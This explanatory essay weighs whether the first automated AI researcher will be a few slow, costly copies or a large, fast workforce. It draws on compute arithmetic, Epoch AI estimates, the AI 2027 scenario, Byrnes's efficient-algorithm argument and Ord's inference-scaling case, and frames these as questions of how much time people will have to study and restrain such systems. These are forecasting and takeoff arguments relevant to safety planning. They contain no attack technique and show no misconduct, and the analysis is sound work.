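# Will the first automated AI researcher be slow and costly or fast and cheap, and what follows for safety planning?

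## What "slow" and "fast" mean for an automated AI researcher

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the whole job of a skilled AI researcher by itself, from choosing questions to interpreting results. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave March 2028 as its target in *Research acceleration*, a progress report from September 2026.

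People who expect an automated AI researcher disagree about how fast and how expensive the first one will be. Some expect it to be slow, and so expensive that even a rich company can run only a few copies. Others expect a workforce that is larger, faster and cheaper than the human staff from the start. How much time people will have to study and restrain these systems before much stronger ones follow depends a good deal on who is right. But "slow" and "fast" each combine several measurements, so a system can be fast by one and slow by another, and the word "first" is ambiguous in the same way.

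### The job, and the part of it that machines do now

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, uses a coarser division between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists think up hypotheses, decide which experiments are worth the computing power and try to make sense of unexpected results. Engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets.

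A coding assistant is on the engineer's side of that line. It writes the code a person asks for, and the person decides what to do with it. The tool can save hours of work and still be far from an automated researcher, because the person chooses the experiment and interprets the result.

OpenAI's "research intern", a goal the company said in its September report that it had reached, sits somewhere between the two. By an intern, OpenAI means a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system does far more than autocomplete, but someone else still defines its tasks. OpenAI says humans also choose the company's priorities, pick which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing or releasing a system. Its usage data are consistent with this. The company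 sorted the output of its coding agents, which write code, run it and read the results on their own, into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the output. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

The full researcher would also have to make the decisions. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the aim as "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI wants the system to work under human supervision, which the definition above allows as long as the supervisor does none of the research. OpenAI's stated target includes no price or speed, so a system that took a month and a million dollars to do a human's week of work could meet it.

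### Tokens, inference compute and time horizon

Developers train a language model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months on many chips, until it predicts text and solves practice problems well. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computing power used to run it is called inference compute. A company has a limited number of chips, so a chip running AI researchers can't train a new model or serve customers at the same time.

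Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token a given model writes takes a similar amount of computation, so the token count is a rough measure of the computation used, and companies bill by it. Current models also reason at length in writing before they answer. Up to a point, users can get better results from the same model by paying for more tokens, which allow longer reasoning, more attempts, or more agents on one problem. This is called inference scaling, and much of the argument for a slow first system depends on it.

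Time horizon is the usual measure of how hard a task an AI agent can manage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, maintains a record of these measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times human experts on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the figure at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured early in 2026. The newest models have no figure, partly because METR's tasks are becoming too easy; METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

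The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the model works. The model might finish in twenty minutes or two days, for three dollars or three thousand, and the horizon would be the same. For its forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) adds a condition on speed and cost, counting a task only if the AI completes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would. Anyone who reads a horizon as a forecast of cheap labour implicitly assumes the same condition.

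### Five properties under two words

Serial speed is how much work one copy of the system finishes per hour of clock time, compared with one human researcher. An agent that writes a script in ten seconds and then waits six hours for an experiment is not thousands of times faster than a person at research. When Lifland and Jurkovic write of an AI that is 30 times as fast, they mean that it finishes tasks in a thirtieth of the time, however fast it "thinks".

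The cost ratio is the cost of having an AI complete a task divided by the cost of having a human complete it. Parallel copies are the instances that can run at once. Quality is how the work compares with that of the best humans, above all in what forecasters at the AI Futures Project call research taste, the ability to choose directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats research taste as a separate skill from coding.

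Reliability is how often the system succeeds, and it affects cost. If attempts succeed half the time, independently of each other, and successes can be identified for free, then a success takes two attempts on average and the cost ratio doubles. If identifying successes is expensive, extra attempts help much less, and a person has to review the output. Present agents are close to that 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range on their own. Demanding more reliability also shortens the time horizon. On the kind of curve METR uses, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and Metavert notes that this ratio has stayed roughly constant as models improved.

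An identity ties the number of copies to the hardware:

copies = total inference compute ÷ compute used per copy

If each copy needs ten times the compute, the company runs a tenth as many. The compute per copy is partly a choice, since an operator can often make each copy quicker by giving it more chips, and then has fewer copies. Multiply copies by serial speed and, for work of human quality, the product is the size of the workforce in researcher-equivalents, each one being the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output over the same period. There is a route through money as well:

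researcher-equivalents = inference budget ÷ (cost ratio × cost of one human researcher)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $1 billion a year on AI researchers and that a human researcher costs it $1 million a year. At a cost ratio of 1, where AI work costs the same as equivalent human work, the company gets 1,000 researcher-equivalents. At a ratio of 10 it gets 100, and at one hundredth it gets 100,000. These totals don't depend on serial speed. The 1,000 researcher-equivalents could be 20 copies working at 50 times human speed or 2,000 copies working at half human speed, for the same total cost. So a system can be slow or costly without being both, though people often mention the two together.

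OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures the agents' running time in eight-hour days. Converting that time into output would require knowing the agents' serial speed, quality and reliability, so the ratio need not amount to three extra researchers for each human one, a possibility Jungco (2026) raised in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

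### A hundred agent-years in four days

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. An internal OpenAI model proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

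Ten thousand agents for 88 hours makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of a single agent running day and night. That is a ceiling, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At that rate the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. Outsiders do not know what the internal model costs to run, and the sum leaves out everything the agents read, but the order of magnitude looks right: OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). (The dispute over credit does not touch the arithmetic.)

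This was very fast in elapsed time, taking less than four days to answer a question that had stood for about 90 years. It was also cheap per agent-hour, at roughly $7, but the total was $6.5 million, which few research groups could spend on one attempt at one problem. The serial speed of a single agent is unknown, because thousands of agents shared the work and no human had finished the same task for comparison.

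The agent-hours needed also differed greatly between related problems. On the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, nearly 100 agents settled a similar question in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. That is under 1% of the later Navier–Stokes total, even though the Navier–Stokes agents could build on the Euler result. A cost ratio therefore applies to a particular system on a particular task, and a single figure for "the" automated researcher will hide wide variation.

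The number of copies also depends on what counts as one copy. *Building AI Research Fleets* describes automated research as hundreds of instances that redundantly process the same text in a shared chat, and defends the apparent waste as a source of flexibility. If a single agent can match a good researcher, OpenAI's chips gave it 10,000 researchers that week, but if it takes the whole ensemble to match one very good mathematician, the same chips gave it only one. In the second case, each result cost millions of dollars, and the "compute used per copy" in the identity is the compute of the whole ensemble.

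Mathematics is also a favorable test for AI systems. Once someone has translated a proof into a formal language such as Lean, which took another 17 hours here, a computer can check it line by line, so a thousand failed ideas use up only tokens. Much of AI research has no such automatic check, and its failed ideas use up experiments. The agents also had help from OpenAI's staff, who chose the problems, saw from the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the promising one, shifted the agents, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to carry insights between groups. OpenAI had set the system on the other open Millennium problems too, but announced no solutions to them.

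### Three readings of "first"

A company that announces the first automated AI researcher could mean that its system can do the job at some price, however high. It could mean that the system does the job for less than a human costs. Or it could mean that the company has handed its researchers' work over to the system.

OpenAI's target best fits "able at any price" because it sets no price limit. A developer can increase ability by spending more on inference compute, so the first success under this definition will probably be expensive, much as the Navier–Stokes proof was. This initially favors the view that the first automated AI researcher will be slow and costly.

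The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A system that cost ten times as much as the staff would not meet the threshold, however capable it was. By definition, then, the first system to meet it will cost about as much as the staff or less, though it could still take a long time to do the work.

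"Replacing staff" is a stricter standard still. The AI Futures Project's milestones include an Automated Coder, which replaces a company's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all its human researchers obsolete. Both require many copies that are reliable enough to work without supervision. Google DeepMind has a second threshold that also depends on actual use. It applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" to well above the historical pace, so a company could have a capable system for a year without reaching it.

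Some definitions require the system to be fast and cheap. Lifland and Jurkovic define a "superhuman coder" as a system with which a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. The first superhuman coder will therefore be fast and numerous by definition. But they list cost and speed as a separate gap, which developers still have to close after a system can do the coding at human cost and speed. Any slow period would occur while developers are closing that gap.

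### The two pictures

In the slow scenario, the first system that can do a researcher's whole job is a very large model that reasons at great length, tries many approaches and discards most of them. It takes a week or more to do what a human researcher does in a week, and costs several times the researcher's pay. The company can run perhaps a few dozen copies without taking too much computing power from its training runs and customers, and it reserves them for problems its staff couldn't solve. Humans continue to do most of the research until engineers bring the cost down.

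In the fast picture, the parts of the job become cheap to automate one after another, well before any system can do all of them. By the time AI can do the last part, the company already has the chips to run the complete system at scale. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, with enough extra compute to run them all. The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a much more extreme thought experiment, with 200,000 copies that each match the best human researcher but work 50 times as fast. By the multiplication above, that is ten million researcher-equivalents.

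Neither picture specifies when the first automated AI researcher will arrive. The AI Futures Project's model separates timelines, which cover when a capability arrives, from takeoff, which covers how quickly things move afterwards. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* likewise discusses what happens if AI research becomes automatic and leaves aside how soon. Two forecasters can agree on an arrival date of March 2028 and still differ a thousandfold on how many copies will be running that month. However, an early arrival does make a slow start more likely, other things being equal, because a company that will pay any price gets its first automated researcher sooner, and gets a costlier one, than a company that waits for the price to fall.

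## The case for a large, fast workforce from the start

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first automated AI researcher will therefore have the chips to run many copies. Each copy can work day and night and write faster than a person can think. So, the argument goes, the first automated AI researcher will amount to a large, fast workforce from the start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in 2024, describing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected the chips that trained such a model to run millions of copies of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

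### From one training run to many copies

Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. A language model with N parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, needs about 2N FLOP to write one token. Training takes about 6N FLOP for every token of text the model learns from, because the chips must also work out how to adjust each parameter. If the training text has D tokens, then

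training compute ÷ compute per token written = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

With the computation used to train it, a model of any size could write three times as much text as it learned from. If a model learns from 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could write 60 trillion tokens over the next 100 days, or 600 billion a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, the training chips could do as much thinking each day as 2.5 million people.

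Real chips fall short of this because, to write text, they have to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory and spend much of their time waiting. Epoch assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, while 40% is a common assumption for training. This correction reduces the 2.5 million to between 300,000 and 1.9 million.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, similarly estimated in 2023 that the chips used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected the number of copies to grow with later models. If the next model has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the text, training compute rises a hundredfold but the compute needed to generate each token rises only tenfold, so the chips used to train it can run ten times as many copies.

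Longer working hours add to the total, since a copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, against a person's 40. Copies also produce text quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a calculation of how many users the world's chips can serve, assumes at least 35 tokens a second per user, about four times the speed of human thought. The speed advantage in research would be smaller, because copies would have to wait for experiments. Running agents in parallel and around the clock is already normal at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of the company's daily users of its coding agent regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026.

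### Twenty million researchers

The best-known names behind a workforce estimate of this kind belong to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They conclude that one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Frontier companies now employ thousands. The calculation, in the paper's supplement, is one division:

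10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens in a day. Models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Taking that average as one researcher-day, Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips could run 20 million automated researchers. They allow the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

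The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated OpenAI's daily supply of tokens in two ways in October 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a unit of computing power) for running models, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data gave a similar figure of about 20 trillion, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for software that calls the model directly. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

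Epoch again used two methods to convert tokens into workers. The first divides the daily token count by 240,000, the number of tokens in a day of human thought, which gives 80 million workers. The second accounts for the possibility that a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a human one. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and Epoch said explicitly that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people.

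### The price of an expert

To get from GPT-5's workers to automated AI researchers, Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The whole estimate depends on this assumption. If an expert-level system needs a hundred times the compute for a day's research, the estimate falls from 20 million workers to 200,000.

Falling prices are the main reason to accept the premise. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a workforce of up to 100 million human-equivalents. He pointed out that OpenAI charged no more for GPT-4 at its launch than it had for GPT-3, though GPT-4 was far more capable.

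However, falling prices for existing abilities don't make a new ability cheap. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress, notes that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive even as the cost of any given ability falls sharply. The first automated AI researcher will by definition be one of the most advanced systems, and its developer may have needed heavy inference scaling to make it work. It is much safer to assume low costs for the system a company is running a year later.

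### Does a researcher-day still take 500,000 tokens?

The RE-Bench figure comes from 2024 models, which wrote shorter reasoning than current ones. It also measures how much the models wrote, whether or not they did a day's worth of human work. A model that gave up early would lower the average amount written and so raise the estimated number of researchers. RE-Bench tasks are well-defined engineering problems, so the figure leaves out the work of deciding what to investigate.

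Newer evidence points to a higher number. Epoch's range for GPT-5 runs from slightly above the RE-Bench figure to 16 times as much. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged at least 1.2 million tokens each in eight hours, though nobody knows how much human work that replaced. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, which tries to predict the electricity use of AI labour, also identifies tokens per unit of useful work as the poorly measured variable.

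A few million tokens per researcher-day now seems a fairer guess, which moves the estimate to the low end of Chan and colleagues' range. But the supply of tokens has grown since Epoch's count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Tripling the supply to 30 trillion tokens and raising the requirement to 5 million per researcher-day gives 6 million researchers.

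The token figure would have to be too low by a factor of 2,000 for the automated workforce to be only as large as the current staff of the frontier AI companies. Epoch put that staff at around 10,000 in total, and 10 trillion tokens a day would support only that many researchers if each used a billion tokens a day instead of the 500,000 estimated from RE-Bench. At a billion tokens a day, the Navier–Stokes proof, which used 130 billion tokens, would represent 130 days of one person's work, which is hard to believe for such an old problem. At 500,000 tokens a day, it would represent about a thousand working years. The right figure for that problem is probably somewhere between the two, though AI research may use tokens less efficiently than mathematics does.

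### Other ways to count a copy

The size of the workforce depends heavily on how many tokens count as one human workday. The table shows the workforce size under several measures, all for a supply of 10 trillion tokens a day.

| Yardstick for one human workday | Tokens per workday | Resulting workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 300 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 150,000 | 65 million |
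| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 40 million |
| What models wrote on RE-Bench | 500,000 | 20 million |
| What GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks | 0.8–8 million | 1–12 million |
| Computation in a human brain | (counted in FLOP) | about 100,000 |

The typing and reading rows make the AI look better than it is, since a researcher's typing is a poor measure of the thought behind it. Only the rows for RE-Bench and METR's tasks are based on work that models did.

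The last row is based on the brain's computation instead of tokens. Joe Carlsmith, who surveyed the neuroscience for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 FLOP a second is probably enough to match what a human brain does. For comparison, Epoch divided OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day by that rate and got about 100,000 brains running around the clock. This is far below the other rows because a model like GPT-5, writing at the speed of human thought, uses hundreds of times less computation than Carlsmith's figure. If research of human quality turns out to need as much computation as a brain, the small amount of computation today's models use per token is misleading.

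These rows leave no compute for customers. AI 2027 assumes that its leading company devotes 6% of its compute to running AI researchers. That share of OpenAI's 2025 capacity for running models would support 1.2 million researchers at the RE-Bench rate, but only 6,000 at the brain rate. The lower figure is no longer overwhelming, although those researchers would work around the clock. A company could also rent more chips. If its system could do any remote job, it could outbid almost every other customer for cloud computing as soon as existing contracts allowed.

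### The copies in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a large, fast workforce in two steps. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million at normal speed. Agent-3 is not yet an automated AI researcher, because its research taste is weak and humans still manage it. Agent-4 follows in September 2027, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, which is equivalent to 15 million researchers if the copies work as fast as they think.

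Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, derived its copy counts and speeds from hardware forecasts. A chip that serves many copies at once is more efficient because it can fetch the model's parameters once for all of them, but each copy waits longer for its next token. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works through the extremes for 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With 440 copies on each chip, the company can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If it instead spreads the model over groups of ten chips, with ten copies per group, it can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only about a fifteenth as much text in total.

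Dean chose a point between the extremes, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. (The scenario itself uses somewhat fewer copies.) The early-2027 workforce would write about 6 trillion tokens a day, close to the 10 trillion that Chan and colleagues assume for OpenAI today. So the two estimates agree largely because they start from similar amounts of text.

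The speeds depend on the specialised chips, which Dean expected the leading company to design with help from its own AI. Epoch's minimum speed for serving users today, 35 tokens a second, is less than a sixth of Dean's figure for early 2027. If the first automated AI researcher arrives before these chips, there could be many copies of it, each running much more slowly than Dean expected.

Dean also explains why each copy in the scenario is cheap to run. In his account, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while its abilities grow. He attributes this to better algorithms and to distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model to reproduce what a costlier one does. OpenBrain's earlier systems do much of this work, and Agent-3 has spent six months making AI cheaper to run by the time Agent-4 can do all of a researcher's job. This is a better argument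 for a large, fast workforce than the ratio of training to inference alone, because it explains why the first complete AI researcher might be cheap as well as numerous. The argument works only if a superhuman coder arrives well before the complete researcher, and if a shortage of coding labour had been limiting efficiency gains.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its dates several times. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In December 2025 the group published a model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. The forecasts then moved partway back toward the earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for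 the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Two changes in the August update slightly weaken the case for a fast workforce, though the update gives no new count of copies. The forecasters now include the time a company needs to retrain a model before better algorithms take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also accept that a company may automate coding with AIs that do the work less efficiently than people. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo expects coding to be about 20 times as fast when the Automated Coder arrives, compared with the full model's median of 32.

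Delay by itself would make the initial workforce larger. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4 times a year, so if the first automated researcher arrived a year later and each copy needed the same amount of compute, the company could run 3.4 times as many copies.

### A kind of AI that needs far less compute

The discussion so far has treated the first automated AI researcher as a large language model. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, doubts that language models will ever do the job alone. He expects someone to invent a different and far more efficient kind of AI, probably in 5 to 25 years. It would appear suddenly, after the world had already built chips for other purposes. His argument leads to the most extreme conclusion of any for a large, fast workforce.

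Byrnes concludes from the human cortex that a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence exists and that language models lack it. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, which he interprets as one general learning algorithm repeated many times. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specify the rest of the body. The cortex evolved on the savannah, and humans later used it, without any redesign, to develop farming, science and rockets. Byrnes guesses that a system with this recipe could match a human, at human speed, while running on about one gaming graphics card. He also guesses that training it from scratch would take a thousandth or less of the compute used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

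In this argument, the workforce is large because the chips already exist. The ratio of training to inference compute doesn't matter, because training takes little compute too. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2025, and an H100 is more powerful than a gaming card. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of such systems. He also thinks very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, separates a version that is clearly on the way to human-level AI from one that far surpasses humans. He expects that step to take two years at most and doesn't rule out that a single training run could cover the whole distance, so there would be no slow period to plan for.

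The estimate of one graphics card may be too low. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. At one byte per synapse, a copy would need 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. OpenAI's 2025 chips could then hold only about a thousand separate brains, though copies with identical parameters could share memory.

The main objection is to the suddenness. An invention this profitable should not stay hidden while companies spend billions looking for better AI. Before anyone had a complete version, someone would have an incomplete one good enough to sell, which would attract money and researchers. Developers would also use speed, scale and copying to compensate for the weaknesses of early versions, so progress towards human level would be visible and fairly gradual.

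Byrnes grants that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but replies that important ideas can stay hidden for a long time even when there is a prize for finding them. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which went unproved for more than 160 years until mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. He argues that for progress to be gradual, something would have to hold the new AI back for years at a level that was impressive but not yet superhuman, and he can't think of anything that would. A language model gets a head start by imitating human text, but the AI he has in mind would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it did anything useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but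 going far beyond it took little extra work.

The reply allows for a sudden arrival, but it rests on a guess about an algorithm nobody has seen. Byrnes also wrote in 2025 that language models would remain aids to productivity, like search engines and programming tools. The agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof the following year did much more than that. If language models become automated AI researchers before anyone finds Byrnes's algorithm, the first automated AI researcher will be expensive, and language models may well discover the algorithm themselves.

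## The case for a slow, costly first system

The figure of 20 million automated researchers assumes that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave a reason to doubt this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). A developer can get more ability by training a better model or by letting an existing model think for longer. It pays for most of the training once, but it pays for the longer thinking every time someone uses the system. If developers rely on longer thinking to close the remaining gap to human level, the first automated AI researcher will be expensive to run, and few copies will exist.

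### Fewer copies at a higher price

Ord wrote just after AI companies changed how they made progress. Until 2024 they had mostly scaled up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Late that year, news reports described disappointing results from models much larger than GPT-4, perhaps because the companies were running out of good text. OpenAI had meanwhile released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On a hard mathematics test, o1's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time OpenAI multiplied its inference compute by a given factor.

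In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares pre-training to an employee's schooling, and inference to the time the employee gets for a job. An employee with 1,000 minutes to write a report can draft, criticise and rewrite it, and will do better than one with ten minutes. But each report then takes a hundred times as long.

The same is true of chips. If a developer reaches human level by using 100 times the inference compute on each task, its chips can run only 1% as many copies. The table applies this to Chan and colleagues' estimate. In the last column, the researchers get only 6% of the chips, as in AI 2027.

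| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers on all the chips | Researchers on 6% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20 million | 1.2 million |
| 10 times as many | 2 million | 120,000 |
| 100 times as many | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 times as many | 2,000 | 120 |

In the bottom row, all of OpenAI's chips support 2,000 automated researchers, about as many as a frontier company's current research staff. Using 6% of the chips supports 120, close to the few dozen copies in the slow scenario.

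The Navier–Stokes proof again gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. At 10,000 times the tokens, it would represent only 26 days of one mathematician's work. At 100 times, it would represent about ten years, which is more plausible. AI research could well need a different multiple, but 10,000 looks too high.

The price rises with the compute. Ord gives the example of a system that would have cost $1 an hour if its ability came from pre-training, but costs $10,000 an hour because the ability came from inference. Companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to a $1 system, but hardly anyone would use the $10,000 one at first. Safety researchers could still study it, and governments could see it demonstrated. As the price fell to $5,000, $2,000 and then $1,000, new users would find it worthwhile. The speed of the price cuts would determine how quickly AI entered the economy, with no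 sudden jump when the developer finished training.

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, published Ord's revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Because Ord wrote both versions, their agreement is not independent support. The revision adds that the loss could mean slower copies instead of fewer ones. If each copy had to do a hundred times as much thinking per task, Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed would fall to between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

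Whether the copies are slow depends on how the developer uses the extra compute. If a copy needed a hundred times the 240,000 tokens of a human working day and wrote them in one long chain at 35 tokens a second, that day's work would take it eight days. If the developer instead ran a hundred attempts side by side and kept the best, the work would take two hours and use just as much compute. That works only if the developer can tell which attempt is best and the job isn't a series of steps that each depend on the one before. Research has plenty of such steps, so the first system may well be slow as well as costly.

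### What longer thinking is worth

Ord's original essay included a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Andy Jones, who studied programs that play board games, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI found that ten times the inference often improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. An exponent of 0.7 falls in the middle of this range. It makes ten times the inference equivalent to about five times the pre-training, since 10^0.7 is roughly 5. Ten thousand times the inference is then equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training, or about 600 times as much.

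The rule also implies that the inference route costs about nine times as much per task, close to the tenfold figure Ord uses in the interview. To match a model with ten times the pre-training, a developer needs about 27 times the inference. But the better-trained model also costs more to run. Developers usually split extra training compute evenly between more parameters and more text, so ten times the compute means about three times the parameters, and each token costs about three times as much. Dividing 27 by 3 gives the factor of nine. At the two ends of the range, the factor is about 3 or about 30.

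Ord's 1% is a little too low as a comparison between the two routes, because scaling up pre-training also reduces the number of copies a developer can run. Using 100 times the inference compute is worth 25 times the pre-training compute. A model trained with 25 times the compute would have about five times the parameters, so its developer could run only a fifth as many copies. The inference route leaves a hundredth as many, which is 5% of what the pre-training route would leave.

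The GovAI version omits the formula but keeps the range of 3 to 10, and adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Longer thinking also helps with some tasks much more than others. It helps most with problems that take people a long time and those where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord told 80,000 Hours that models become incoherent whenever their chains of thought grow ten times longer, unless the developer uses reinforcement learning to keep them coherent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer rewards successful attempts.

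*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence about AI research. This benchmark compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, and scores each system by a "compute multiplier", roughly how far its choices stretch the computing power available for experiments. *TasteVal* tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting where the model had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The multiplier rose with the number of tokens across the four settings. So a company can get at least some research taste by spending more on inference compute, and a company in a hurry probably will. The extra thinking in the fourth setting takes place while the agent would have been waiting anyway, so it adds to the cost without necessarily slowing the work.

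### Why the first success should be the most wasteful one

Ord's argument applies only if developers get the new ability from inference. A selection argument gives a reason to expect this of the first system in particular. A reader of *counting agis*, an essay that estimates how many human-level AIs the first developer could run, made the argument informally. He guessed that the first system to transform the world would need "ALL the tricks and compute" available, including long reasoning and perhaps a swarm of millions of copies. If it did need a swarm, the entire swarm would count as one system.

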